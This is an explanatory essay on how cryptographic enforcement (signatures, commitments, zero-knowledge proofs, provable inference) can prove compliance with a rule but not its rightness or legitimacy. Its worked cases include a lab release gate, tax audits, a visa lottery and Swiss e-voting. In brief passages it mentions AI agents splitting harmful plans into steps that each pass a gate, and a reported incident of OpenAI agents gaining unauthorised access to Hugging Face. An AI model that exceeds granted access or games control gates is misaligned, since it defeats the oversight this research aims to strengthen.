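# What technical enforcement can guarantee: compliance with governance rules and the moral correctness of outcomes

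## What compliance, correctness and legitimacy mean

Technical enforcement of governance rules means using cryptography, special hardware and software to hold people or machines to an agreed rule, or to produce evidence that they followed it. Election officials use these methods to let voters check a count, and blockchain organisations use them to pay out money only after a vote. Researchers now propose using the same methods to control which AI models a company may release and what those models may do once in use.

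All of these methods aim at a compliance guarantee, which is an assurance that somebody followed a stated rule, or could not have broken it unnoticed, provided certain assumptions hold. Such a guarantee does not establish whether the rule was good or whether those who wrote it had the right to impose it. Some technical papers acknowledge this limit. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that every action of an AI system should have to pass a fixed checkpoint, but calls that arrangement necessary, not sufficient, for good governance. It leaves the correctness of the policy to human judgment and treats legitimacy as outside its scope.

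### Three questions about one decision

In an invented case, a laboratory has trained a new AI model, and its managers have set a rule that it can be released only if two officers sign and it scores below 5 per cent on a misuse test. The testers send the model 1,000 requests for help in breaking into computers and count 31 useful answers, a score of 3.1 per cent. Both officers sign, and the laboratory publishes the model.

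Did the laboratory follow its rule? That is the question of compliance, and on the records the answer is yes.

Moral correctness concerns whether a decision or its outcome is right by moral standards, whatever rule produced it. A sensible rule doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a well-chosen limit may still allow the release of a model that does harm nobody could have foreseen. A careless limit may also do no damage in a year when no attacker tries the model.

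The rule is legitimate if the managers had the right to make it and to have others respect it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a right comes from consent, fair procedure or good results.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. An engineer who publishes a harmless model at night without any signatures breaks the rule but hurts nobody. A public agency with full legal power to set the limit may choose a foolish one, and a self-appointed committee may choose an excellent one. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar distinction for automated decisions by public bodies and companies. It shows how to prove procedural regularity, meaning that every case was decided under the same announced set of rules, but adds that this does not make the rules good policy. It also argues that compliance matters because examining the merits of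 a rule is fruitless if nobody can establish which rule produced a decision.

### What a computer checks when it checks the rule

Software cannot check whether "two officers signed" in the sense a manager would mean. It relies on two tools from cryptography. The first is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. *Hash function*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, lists two properties that an approved hash function must have. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given value, or find two different inputs that produce the same value. The hash of a model file therefore identifies that file, and if someone swaps the file after the test, the new file will have a different hash.

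A digital signature ties such a fingerprint to a key. Each officer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and everyone else can have the matching public key. The officer's computer hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. To check the signature, anyone can hash the file again and use the public key to test the signature against that hash. According to NIST's *digital signature*, the technique can establish where data came from and that nobody has altered it, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. Several of the definitions collected there add the condition "when properly implemented", and some also require a supporting infrastructure and policy. For instance, somebody has to keep a list of whose key is whose. A signature will still pass the check if a thief made it with the officer's key or if the signed statement is false.

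With these tools the managers' rule becomes a specification, the exact, machine-checkable statement of the rule. Write *H(m)* for the hash of the model file *m*, and *s* for the score in per cent. The publishing software then releases *m* only if:

- two different keys on the officers' list have each signed *H(m)*;
- the testers' key has signed the pair *(H(m), s)*; and
- *s* < 5.

The testers sign the hash and the score together so that nobody can attach a good score to a different model. But the translation has changed the rule, replacing "officer" with "key on the list" and "the model's score" with "the number signed with the testers' key". Kroll and colleagues explain that in computer science, a specification is the set of facts about a program that should hold for every input. A rule in ordinary language is looser, often on purpose, so people can always dispute whether the specification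 matches it.

The guarantee also needs a threat model, a statement of who might try to break the rule and what they can do. The release check may stop an impatient engineer who has no signing key, but it does not stop a manager who can add two friends to the officers' list. A designer who considered only the engineer has not so much made a mistake as addressed a narrower threat. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of governance mechanisms for AI models in use, grades how ready each mechanism is for deployment and separately assesses how it fares against adversaries.

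The trusted base is everything that must behave as assumed for the guarantee to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* limits the term to the hardware and software that enforce a security policy, but for governance it must also include keys and people. In the laboratory, it includes the publishing server, the list of keys, the devices that hold the officers' keys, and the testers. "Trusted" here means only that the guarantee fails if the component fails, whether or not the component deserves trust. ATIS's telecommunications glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, notes that correct enforcement also depends on people entering the correct parameters. If the limit is set to 50 when the managers meant 5, a server that runs perfectly will enforce 50.

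The mathematics is also an assumption. "Infeasible" means infeasible by any method known today, and in December 2026 that qualification became more important in practice. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a joint statement by three US cybersecurity bodies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The three bodies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* adds that it remains unclear what the discoveries were. These accounts don't show that hashes or signatures in general have failed, but they give designers a reason to record which algorithm a guarantee rests on and to keep that algorithm replaceable, especially for records that must still serve as evidence in ten years.

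### How every check can pass and the release still be wrong

Even if the cryptography holds, the server works and every line of the specification is met, the release can still be wrong in at least five ways.

1. The managers chose a bad limit. At a score of 3.1 per cent, 100,000 malicious requests bring about 3,100 useful answers, and perhaps nobody did that sum before settling on 5.
2. The test measures the wrong thing. Each of its requests asks for a whole break-in at once, and the model refuses nearly all of them. Real attackers ask for one innocent-looking step at a time, and the model helps with every step.
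3. The score is false. A tester left a safety filter switched on that the public version lacks. The filter sits outside the model file, so the hash matches and the signature is valid.
4. The officers lack authority. One of them left the post in the spring and nobody took her key off the list. Or both are in post, but the law reserves this decision to a regulator.
5. The harm is of a kind that the rule does not mention. The model is little use to burglars of computers, and it repeats strangers' home addresses from its training data.

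The bad limit, the misdirected test and the unmentioned harm are faults in the rule, and they bear on moral correctness. Making a decision that belonged to the regulator is a fault of legitimacy. The false score and the departed officer are harder to classify. The laboratory broke the rule as its managers worded it, since the true score may be above 5 and one of the signers was no longer an officer. But it complied with the specification, since the right keys signed the right kind of data. The guarantee covers only the specification, so a laboratory that relies on it to announce "we followed our release rule" claims more than its software checked.

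Published designs have the same gaps, and some of their designers admit it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a check much like the invented one for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may put new software into service only if the software has passed its tests, the tests exercise at least 80 per cent of the code, two approvals are on file, and no review comments or serious known vulnerabilities are outstanding. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the system confirms only that a source signed a fact, which may be untrue. The organisation still has to decide which actions need a check and whether the policy is the right one. An agent can also request a properly approved action for a bad purpose, or split a harmful plan into steps that each pass. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a physician who writes a formally valid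 prescription for an illegitimate purpose.

The laboratory should extend its rule by lowering the limit, testing for leaked addresses and having a second team repeat the measurements. Each change fixes a real weakness, but the longer rule is still a specification, and somebody has to judge it by a standard that it does not contain. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), which proposes attaching a mathematical proof of compliance to an AI agent's important actions, calls this the specification gap. The paper leaves the gap to governance and risk management, and claims only that its proofs show that the encoded condition was satisfied.

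### Preventing a breach, detecting it, and proving that none occurred

Even within compliance, "enforced" can mean several things. The laboratory might give only its publishing software credentials for the public servers, and have that software refuse any file that does not meet the specification. The software is then a policy gate, a component that every covered action must pass, and it prevents the breach. Prevention is most valuable when nobody can undo the action. For example, the laboratory cannot take back a model once strangers have downloaded it.

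Alternatively, the system might let every engineer publish and record each publication in a tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes to past entries. A reviewer compares the log with the rule the next morning. This arrangement detects breaches but prevents them only by deterring people who expect to be held accountable. *The Two Boundaries* therefore argues that monitoring a system is not governing it. That seems right for irreversible actions but too strong as a general claim, since a reviewer may notice a problem that no gate's author anticipated. Kroll and colleagues combine the two approaches by using technical checks built in beforehand to ensure that evidence exists for later review.

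Proving compliance to an outsider is a further requirement, because a laboratory may be certain that its gate works and still have only its word to offer a regulator. Kroll and colleagues distinguish evidence that persuades only a system's operator, evidence for a chosen overseer, and evidence for the public, and they prefer the last where secrecy permits it. Digital signatures help because, as NIST explains in an earlier edition of its signature standard, they reveal unauthorised changes to data and let the recipient show a third party who signed. A regulator who has the file, the signatures and the list of keys can repeat the laboratory's check of the approvals without relying on anyone else's calculation.

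The regulator learns about only one release this way. To show that no breach occurred all year, the laboratory must also show that no model left by another route. An employee who walks out with a copy on a drive, for example, leaves no entry in any log. A claim that something never happened therefore depends on complete coverage of the ways it could have happened, which is often harder to establish than the validity of any single record.

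*Beyond Training* divides its catalogue along similar lines, into verification and enforcement. Enforcement includes limits on the rate of use, gates on agents' actions, and off-switches. Verification includes reports that a developer ran a particular test and got a particular result, though the paper warns that such reports are descriptive and neither independent nor cryptographic. The laboratory's 3.1 per cent is such a result. The testers' signature shows that the figure came from them, but outsiders still have only the testers' word that it is true.

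### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

The usual safeguard against a rule that produces a wrong outcome is a person who reviews the case. AI agents make that review harder. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, that current agent designs get in the overseer's way, and that long use of automation erodes the skills oversight requires. Their position paper draws on automation research from several fields and on users' own reports, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, guesses that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents at once.

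In July, a large number of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident in August. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, treats the case as a sign that machines now coordinate so fast that institutions can only investigate afterwards. If so, enforcement has to rely more on automatic gates, whose designers must decide in advance what to allow. The gates will then repeat any mistake in their specification as fast as the agents act.

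Outsiders are also about to examine developers' controls. In an older report, OpenAI acknowledged that people outside a company find it hard to verify whether its AI systems reflect its stated principles, and recommended third-party audits among other remedies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December 2026 six companies that had signed the voluntary White House Accord, including OpenAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the auditors' task as assessing whether internal controls and detection mechanisms function properly. An auditor who assessed only that would pass a gate that had enforced the 5 per cent limit on every release, even if the managers had chosen a bad limit.

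## Proving that one rule was applied to every case

The regulator in the laboratory case can repeat the release check because he can see the rule, the file and the signatures. A tax office cannot publish the signs that trigger an audit, because tax cheats would learn to avoid them, or the tax returns, because that would expose everyone who filed one. Someone who gets an audit letter may well wonder whether an official singled her out instead of following the rule. Kroll and colleagues point out that publishing the rule would not settle this, since she still could not tell whether the office had used it on her.

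One proposal is to use two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. An office that uses both can show that it fixed its rule before it saw the cases and then applied that one rule to all of them, while keeping the rule and the cases secret.

### Sealing a number

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a hidden file or number, so nobody can change that content later without being noticed. Whoever makes the commitment keeps an opening key. To open the commitment, they reveal the content and the key, and anyone can check both against the published value.

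A commitment should be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the content. It should also be binding, so that its maker cannot open it to any other content. A plain hash is binding but not always hiding. If the tax office hashed a threshold that must be a whole number from 0 to 10, anybody could hash all eleven candidates and see which one matched. The office therefore hashes the threshold together with a random number, which serves as the opening key.

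One common method, the Pedersen commitment, uses a public prime *p* and two other public numbers, *h* and *g*. To commit to a number *a*, the office draws a random key *r* and publishes the remainder when *h*^*r* · *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. Real systems use primes of about 600 digits, but *p* = 23, *h* = 2 and *g* = 3 are enough to show the method. With these numbers, the remainders of the powers of *h* and *g* repeat every eleven steps, so an exponent of 12 counts as 1 and an exponent of −1 counts as 10.

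Suppose the office's secret rule is to audit anyone whose deductions exceed four tenths of income. It draws the key 5 and computes 2^5 · 3^4 = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. In January it prints the 16 in a newspaper, which establishes the date. The 16 reveals nothing about the threshold, because every threshold from 0 to 10 gives 16 with exactly one key.

With numbers this small, the commitment is not binding, because the office can find another threshold and key that give 16 by trial and error. With a 600-digit prime, nobody knows a feasible way to do that, provided the office does not know which power of *h* equals *g*. A Swiss voting system later failed to ensure that condition.

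Even with a sound commitment, the office has some room to cheat. It might publish a meaningless number that it cannot open, or refuse to open a genuine one. Kroll and colleagues note that a court could then assume the worst about the contents, as US courts may when a party destroys electronic evidence. The court still would not know what the rule was.

### Proving something about a sealed number

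A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The tax office could use one in January to show that it can open its 16, without telling anyone the threshold. The exchange takes four steps.

1. The office draws two random numbers, say 9 and 6, and sends the checker the remainder of 2^9 · 3^6, which is 4.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 2.
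3. The office multiplies its key and its threshold by the challenge and adds the random numbers. It sends 9 + 2 · 5 = 19, which counts as 8, and 6 + 2 · 4 = 14, which counts as 3.
4. The checker works out 2^8 · 3^3 and 4 · 16^2. Both leave 12, so the proof passes.

Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof. The first is completeness, which means that an honest prover with a true statement always passes. Here the two sides must agree because the office built its answers from the same exponents used to compute the 4 and the 16.

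Soundness means nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. If the office could answer two different challenges after sending the same 4, it could subtract one set of answers from the other and calculate an opening of the 16. An office without an opening can therefore prepare for at most one challenge. Its chance of passing is one in eleven here, and practically zero when the challenge is a number of 70 or 80 digits.

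Zero knowledge means the checker learns only that the statement is true. The second answer, 3, depends on the threshold, but the random 6 masks it, so every threshold remains possible. More generally, someone who picks the challenge and the answers first can calculate an opening message to fit them, and so forge a record of the exchange without knowing any secret. Since the forgery looks just like a genuine record, the genuine record cannot reveal the secret either. The genuine record convinces the checker only because he knows he chose the challenge after the office sent its opening message.

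To avoid holding this conversation with every taxpayer, the office can calculate the challenge itself by hashing its first message together with the statement it wants to prove, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The office has no control over the hash, so the hash can replace the checker's random choice, and the office can print a single proof for everyone. For more complicated statements, general-purpose systems translate a computer program into equations and prove that the program ran correctly. Some of these proofs are smaller than 200 bytes and a computer can check them in milliseconds, although producing them takes much more work. Kroll and colleagues concede that their methods may be too inefficient for some applications.

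### One tax return from filing to challenge

In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the authority publishes a commitment *A* to its policy, a commitment *B* to the inputs in the case and a commitment *C* to the decision. For each decision, it also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the policy in *A* to the inputs in *B* gives the decision in *C*.

In the tax example, *A* is 16, the January commitment to the threshold. In April a woman files a return on which her deductions are six tenths of her income. The office commits to that 6 with the key 3, which gives *B* = 13. Six is more than the threshold of four, so the rule selects her for an audit. The office writes "audit" as 1 and commits to it with the key 8, which gives *C* = 9. It then publishes 16, 13 and 9 with a proof that it knows a threshold inside 16, a figure inside 13 and a decision inside 9, and that the decision is 1 exactly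 when the figure is greater than the threshold.

The office also sends the woman her decision and the keys 3 and 8. She calculates that 2^3 · 3^6 leaves a remainder of 13, so the office used the figure she filed. She also checks that 2^8 · 3^1 leaves 9, that the first number is the one printed in January, and that the proof passes. Her neighbour deducted three tenths and is told he will not be audited. His published numbers are 16, 3 and 12. Because his first number is the same as hers, they both know that the office used one threshold for the two cases. A journalist can make the same comparison for every return without learning anybody's figures.

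If the woman goes to court, a judge can order the office to open the 16 by producing the threshold 4 and the key 5, and the judge can do the sum herself. The early date also matters because a corrupt office that already knew whom it wanted to audit could write the rule to fit that person's return.

No proof can stop people from learning about the threshold from the decisions. The woman knows that six tenths led to an audit, and her neighbour knows that three tenths did not. If they compare cases, they can work out that the threshold is 3, 4 or 5. A zero-knowledge proof adds nothing to what the decisions reveal, but thousands of decisions may reveal a good deal.

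Besides consistency, the office could prove that each decision would have been the same if the taxpayer's sex were reversed, because the program can calculate the decision both ways and compare the results. The committed policy could also be an AI model. But a model derives its rule from data, so nobody has written down a rule that the proof could confirm, and policymakers have to decide which of the model's properties they want certified.

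### A visa lottery that outsiders could check

Consistency is harder to prove when a rule involves chance, because a rigged draw could produce any result that a fair one could. When Kroll and colleagues wrote, the US State Department held a yearly lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas for people from countries that send few immigrants. A computer put the applicants from each country in random order. The government then calculated how many to accept from each country, took that number from the top of each country's list and screened them for eligibility.

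Some applicants suspected that the government was favouring its friends. This suspicion could endanger the winners, since people at home might think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the Americans. The department had also first reported wrong results in the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management.

Publishing the program would not have helped much. It apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would have got a different list of winners. The department also could not publish the list of applicants, because many of them did not want anyone to know they had applied. If it had published numbers in place of names, an official could have waited for the draw and then given a winning number to a friend.

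In the redesign, the department publishes a commitment to its source code in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, long before the draw. It also commits to the data in every application. The program calculates its random numbers from a seed, a short random number that always produces the same sequence, instead of drawing its own. After the draw, the department publishes a proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications with that seed, gives the announced result. An auditor can later open the commitment to the code and compare the program with the statute.

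Whoever controls the seed controls the winners, so Kroll and colleagues would have several parties who distrust one another produce it jointly. For example, if the department contributes the digit 7, a charity 4 and a public draw 9, the seed is 0, the last digit of their sum. The result is random if at least one digit is random and the others were fixed without knowledge of it. The department must therefore commit to its 7 before it hears the other digits, or it could choose whichever digit gave the result it wanted. The organisers also need to decide beforehand what happens if someone dislikes the result and refuses to open a commitment.

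Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) applies the same idea to airport searches. The security agency commits to a secret number, then someone rolls dice in public. The two numbers together determine whom the officers search. A traveller can later repeat the calculation, and if the result does not match the agency's announcement, anyone else can verify her accusation.

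Public draws can be rigged or biased by accident. Kroll and colleagues mention weighted dice and ping-pong balls chilled in a freezer so that they can be picked out by touch. The American draft lottery of 1969 favoured some months of birth over others, although nobody had tampered with it. Newer online services have many computers jointly produce public random numbers, but Choi, in a doctoral dissertation at New York University, finds that many of these services rest on ad hoc designs without a common set of principles.

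### Invented entrants and convenient seeds

Kroll and colleagues concede in footnotes that a dishonest department might still fix the lottery by adding invented applicants, whom they call shills. If a shill won, an official could give the place to anyone he liked. With a million real entries and 10,000 shills, about 500 of the 50,000 places would go to shills, and the proof would still pass because the program really did run on the committed list. An applicant can use the opening key to her own entry to check that she is on the list, but she cannot tell whether the other entries belong to real people. Kroll and colleagues call the problem "technically nontrivial" and point to research on verifiable voting, which has methods against extra ballots.

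The department could also try seeds in private and announce one that produces the result it wants. An applicant with a 1 per cent chance will win with about ten of the first thousand seeds, and a computer can try thousands in minutes. A jointly produced seed prevents that, but the department may still be able to choose the order of the applications. If the program assigns random numbers in that order, an official who knows the seed can calculate the sequence and move a friend to a winning position. To prevent this, the department must commit to the order before anyone knows the seed, or make each applicant's random number depend on the application itself.

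Officials would still screen the winners after the draw, and the proof does not cover that screening. An official who wanted to keep someone out could reject the application at the interview without tampering with the lottery.

If the department closed all these gaps, it would have shown that every applicant had the chance the statute gave them, but not that a lottery is a sensible or just way to hand out visas. As Kroll and colleagues put it, procedural regularity does not "guarantee that such practices are themselves good policy". They add that software verification, a related technique that proves mathematically that a program matches its specification, shows "nothing about whether the specification is sufficiently detailed, correct, lawful, or socially acceptable". A tax office that had committed in January to auditing everyone born in March could prove just as easily that it had followed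 its rule.

Kroll, the lead author, did not see this as a defect. In a talk summarised on Microsoft's website, he argued that legislators often leave laws ambiguous because they could not agree on anything more exact, so people have to settle afterwards what the law allows. The proofs supply evidence for these disputes, so they are worth little where no court or legislature will consider it.

### When the taxpayer is the one who lies

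The scheme has to protect an honest office as well as an honest taxpayer. Suppose the woman did file six tenths, but tells a newspaper that she filed three tenths and that the office altered her return. In the original scheme the office itself made the commitment to her figure, so nobody can tell from the published 13 which of them is lying.

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, report that any subject could falsely accuse the authority in Kroll's method of misbehaving, a weakness that an earlier analysis had found. Kroll's own security analysis was informal and considered only how to hold the authority to account. Künnemann and colleagues define a system as accountable if it can always identify the parties who caused a violation by departing from the agreed steps, and blames nobody when there was no violation.

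The researchers proposed two repairs. In the first, both sides sign their messages, and the taxpayer makes and signs a second commitment to her own figure, which goes into the public log. If she later claims to have filed a 3, anyone can check her claim against that commitment. In the second, she chooses the commitment that the office must use in its proof, so a second one isn't needed. The researchers checked each version with a program that searches for attacks and checks proofs, which verified the first in roughly two hours and the second in about half an hour.

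The paper states the limits of this result. The researchers left out the random choices, so they did not verify the lottery. An authority can still stall and never finish. When the log is corrupt, the judge sometimes has to ask an outside source, which the paper calls an oracle, whether the decision was still correct. The researchers want any journalist or member of the public to be able to act as judge, but only someone who can consult the secret rule could answer that question. They also assume that a commitment opens only to the value inside it.

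### A valid proof of altered votes

That assumption failed in Switzerland. Swiss Post planned to offer cantons sVote, an internet voting system made by Scytl. Before the system decrypts the votes, a series of servers re-encrypts and shuffles them so that nobody can link a ballot to a voter. A dishonest server could use the shuffle to swap votes, so each server has to prove that the votes it passes on are the votes it received. The proof relies on Pedersen commitments, which the tax office also used.

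Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, found that a server could know a secret that stops its commitments from binding it. The small example shows what that secret does. The public numbers were *h* = 2 and *g* = 3, and 2^8 leaves 3 on division by 23. Whoever knows that 8, called a trapdoor, can open a commitment to any value. To change a committed value *a* into *b*, one replaces the key *r* with

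*r′* = *r* + 8(*a* − *b*).

The tax office committed to the threshold 4 with the key 5. To change the threshold to 7, it calculates a new key, 5 + 8(4 − 7) = −19, which counts as 3. With that key, 2^3 · 3^7 also leaves 16. The office could now use the threshold 4 to audit one person who deducted six tenths and the threshold 7 to spare a friend who deducted the same. Both proofs would pass against the 16 printed in January.

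In sVote, each server generated its own public numbers by raising a known number to a random exponent. That exponent was the trapdoor, so security depended on the server erasing it, and no outsider could check that it had. Lewis and colleagues forged a proof for an example with four votes, using sVote's representation of each choice as a prime number. They report that the votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 came out as 2, 3, 3 and 7, which changed the winner from choice 2 to choice 3, and that the proof passed verification.

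An attacker would have needed more than the trapdoor. In one version of the attack, whoever controls the first server must also learn the random numbers that voters' devices used to encrypt some of the votes, for instance by infecting the devices. In the other, whoever controls the last server doesn't need those numbers but can add votes only for certain choices. Closer auditing would not have caught either version, because the forged proofs passed every test the auditors had. The remedy was to generate the public numbers by a method that leaves no trapdoor and lets others confirm that there is none.

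Scytl had a formal proof that its system was secure. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think it contained an error, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and did not model how the servers generated the public numbers. They found no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw, and thought it entirely consistent with well-meaning programmers not fully understanding a complex protocol. The researchers Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the flaw independently.

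*How not to prove your election outcome*, a follow-up by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes further faults. In some proofs, the program left part of the statement out of the hash that produces the challenge. A cheating voting device could then choose the statement after it had the challenge, and so prove something false. Other proofs covered the wrong facts, so a vote could be malformed even if every statement proved about it was true. An earlier version that several cantons had used in binding elections also had one of the weaknesses. Haines and colleagues write that, because of these findings, no version of sVote was used in the May 2019 referendum or the federal elections that October.

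Some of the credit goes to Swiss law, which required a public review of the system and allowed anyone to study the code and publish the results. But Swiss Post offered the code under a non-disclosure agreement, and the researchers worked from a copy that was circulating online. Such flaws also occur outside voting. The security firm Zellic found two in gnark, a popular library for producing zero-knowledge proofs. One could let a dishonest prover prove false statements, and the other could in some cases expose the secret data. The developers have fixed both. A tax office that relied on such a library would have to count the library and the method that generated its public numbers as part of the trusted base.

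### Proof of obedience to a secret rule

If the cryptography holds, an authority can use it to show that it obeys rules the public has never seen. Research on government surveillance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology covers a similar case first, and then this one.

In the United States a judge can order a technology company to hand over a suspect's data, and often seals the order and forbids the company to mention it. In 2016 American law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data, concerning 57,392 accounts. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which judges, agencies and companies post cryptographic commitments to their orders, requests and responses on a public ledger. They prove in zero knowledge that each step follows from the one before, for example that an agency asked a company only for what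 the judge had allowed. Courts can also calculate statistics together without disclosing any single case.

The orders in this design are secret, but the law governing them is public, so a citizen who reads the statute and checks the proofs knows which rules the participants followed. The design addresses a real form of abuse. Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. But they acknowledge that technology alone cannot make the ledger match real events. If an agency and a company agree to exchange data without posting anything to the ledger, there is nothing to check.

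In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) go further by letting an agency commit to its records and prove that they follow a rule without revealing either the records or the rule. Nobody can back-date a record. In one variant, the agency must also pay a fee that depends on the contents of its records, such as a charge for breaking a regulation, without revealing those contents. The paper opens with a passage from Kafka about a people whose nobles keep the laws secret. The people believe that the nobles apply the laws scrupulously, but still find it "an extremely painful thing to be ruled by laws that one does not know".

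Cryptography could turn that people's belief into something close to knowledge while keeping the laws just as hidden. Suppose the secret rule lets an agency read anyone's messages whenever a senior official asks. Every search that such an official requested would comply with the rule, and its proof would pass. A citizen who checked every proof could not tell this rule from one that required strong evidence of a crime.

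The agency could narrow the gap by also proving something about the rule itself, for instance that it never permits a search without a judge's signature. Kroll and colleagues describe such proofs about parts of a hidden policy. Somebody still has to decide which properties the public is entitled to know. For the rest, the public depends on a court or legislative committee that is allowed to read the full rule. The commitment lets that body confirm that it was given the same rule the agency applied.

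## Proving which model ran and what properties it has

The tax office's secret rule was a single comparison, but a large language model carries out billions of multiplications to produce each word. A customer who pays for such a model over the internet sees only the text that comes back, so the provider could save money by passing the request to a smaller model. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues present a method designed to prevent this deception with zero-knowledge proofs. Safety auditors also worry that a developer may have modified a model since outsiders evaluated it, so that the results no longer apply, as the research organisation FAR.AI explains on its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*.

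Inference means running a trained model. In provable inference, the provider commits to one model and sends each reply with a proof that this model produces it.

### Turning a network into equations

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and repeats this through many layers. A toy network with three secret weights, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, might receive the inputs 3 and 5 and calculate:

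- *a* = 3*w*₁ + 5*w*₂
- *b* = *a* if *a* is positive, and 0 otherwise
- *y* = *w*₃ · *b*

With the weights 4, −2 and 6, *a* is 2, *b* is 2 and the output *y* is 12. The provider has published a commitment to the weights. It claims to know three weights inside that commitment, and two intermediate numbers, that satisfy all three equations for the inputs 3 and 5 and the output 12. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) write the general form of such a claim as *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *x* is the public input, *y* is the public output, *w* is everything the prover keeps secret, and *C* is a fixed list of additions and multiplications. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper network whose last weight was 5, the output would have been 10. To prove that 10 was right, the provider would have to open the commitment to a different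 weight or make the checker accept a false equation.

The second line of the toy network, "keep it if it is positive", is awkward because it is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Designers handle steps like this with a table of permitted pairs, such as (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The provider then proves that its pair (*a*, *b*) is in the table.

A checker who tested billions of equations one at a time would do as much work as the model. Proof systems avoid this by testing them all together. Take the left side of each equation minus the right side and call the results *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on, all of which are zero if the provider was honest. The checker picks a random number *r* and asks whether

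*e*₁ + *e*₂*r* + *e*₃*r*² + … = 0.

If even one *e* differs from zero, the left side is a polynomial in *r*, and a polynomial with a million terms is zero for fewer than a million values of *r*. Modern systems often work with remainders after division by a prime near 2^64, which allows about 18 billion billion values of *r*. A false equation therefore has less than a one in 18 trillion chance of passing. That chance is too high when the provider calculates its own challenge by hashing, because it could try trillions of variations in private, so designers draw *r* from a larger set. The provider also commits to all the intermediate numbers beforehand, and the checker looks at only a few values derived from them.

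### Anthropic's FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that applies this method to a very large model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team suggests that such proofs could reveal when a routing service swaps models or an attacker alters replies on their way to the user, and could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

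The provider first commits to the model's weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. According to *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival proof system, FlashProve uses a Reed–Solomon code to spread the data over a longer list of numbers, so that any change to the data alters much of the list. The provider then hashes the list. The checker asks to see a few entries, which is enough to catch a change that affects many. Commitments of this kind need no specially generated public numbers, so they avoid the trapdoor that undermined the Swiss voting proofs.

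The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres, handles about 110 tokens per second when it produces proofs. A request of 1,024 tokens therefore takes a little over nine seconds, and its proof is 18.78 megabytes. A customer downloads the 6.5-megabyte fingerprint once and can check each proof on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one.

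That is much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to the Anthropic report described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code.

Proving still takes far more GPU time than running the model. Across the team's runs, FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A provider that spends $1,000 on processing text would need to spend roughly $72,000 more to prove all of it. These figures are for reading prompts. GPUs read prompts much more efficiently than they write replies, so the multiple is probably lower for long replies.

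Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider must commit again. One GPU running continuously would take nearly five years to prove that many requests, but a thousand GPUs would take two days. The limit presumably exists because every proof reveals a few masked entries of the committed list, and the masking eventually runs out. *Sable*'s own proofs have no such masking. Its designers calculate that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so they recommend the system for models whose weights are already public.

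### Three versions of one system

The proofs can be trusted only if the program that checks them is correct, as the faults in Switzerland's voting system demonstrated. FlashProve uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also presents a slow checking program written in Lean, with a proof that the program accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast C++ checking program meant for everyday use has no such proof, but the two programs agreed on every test proof.

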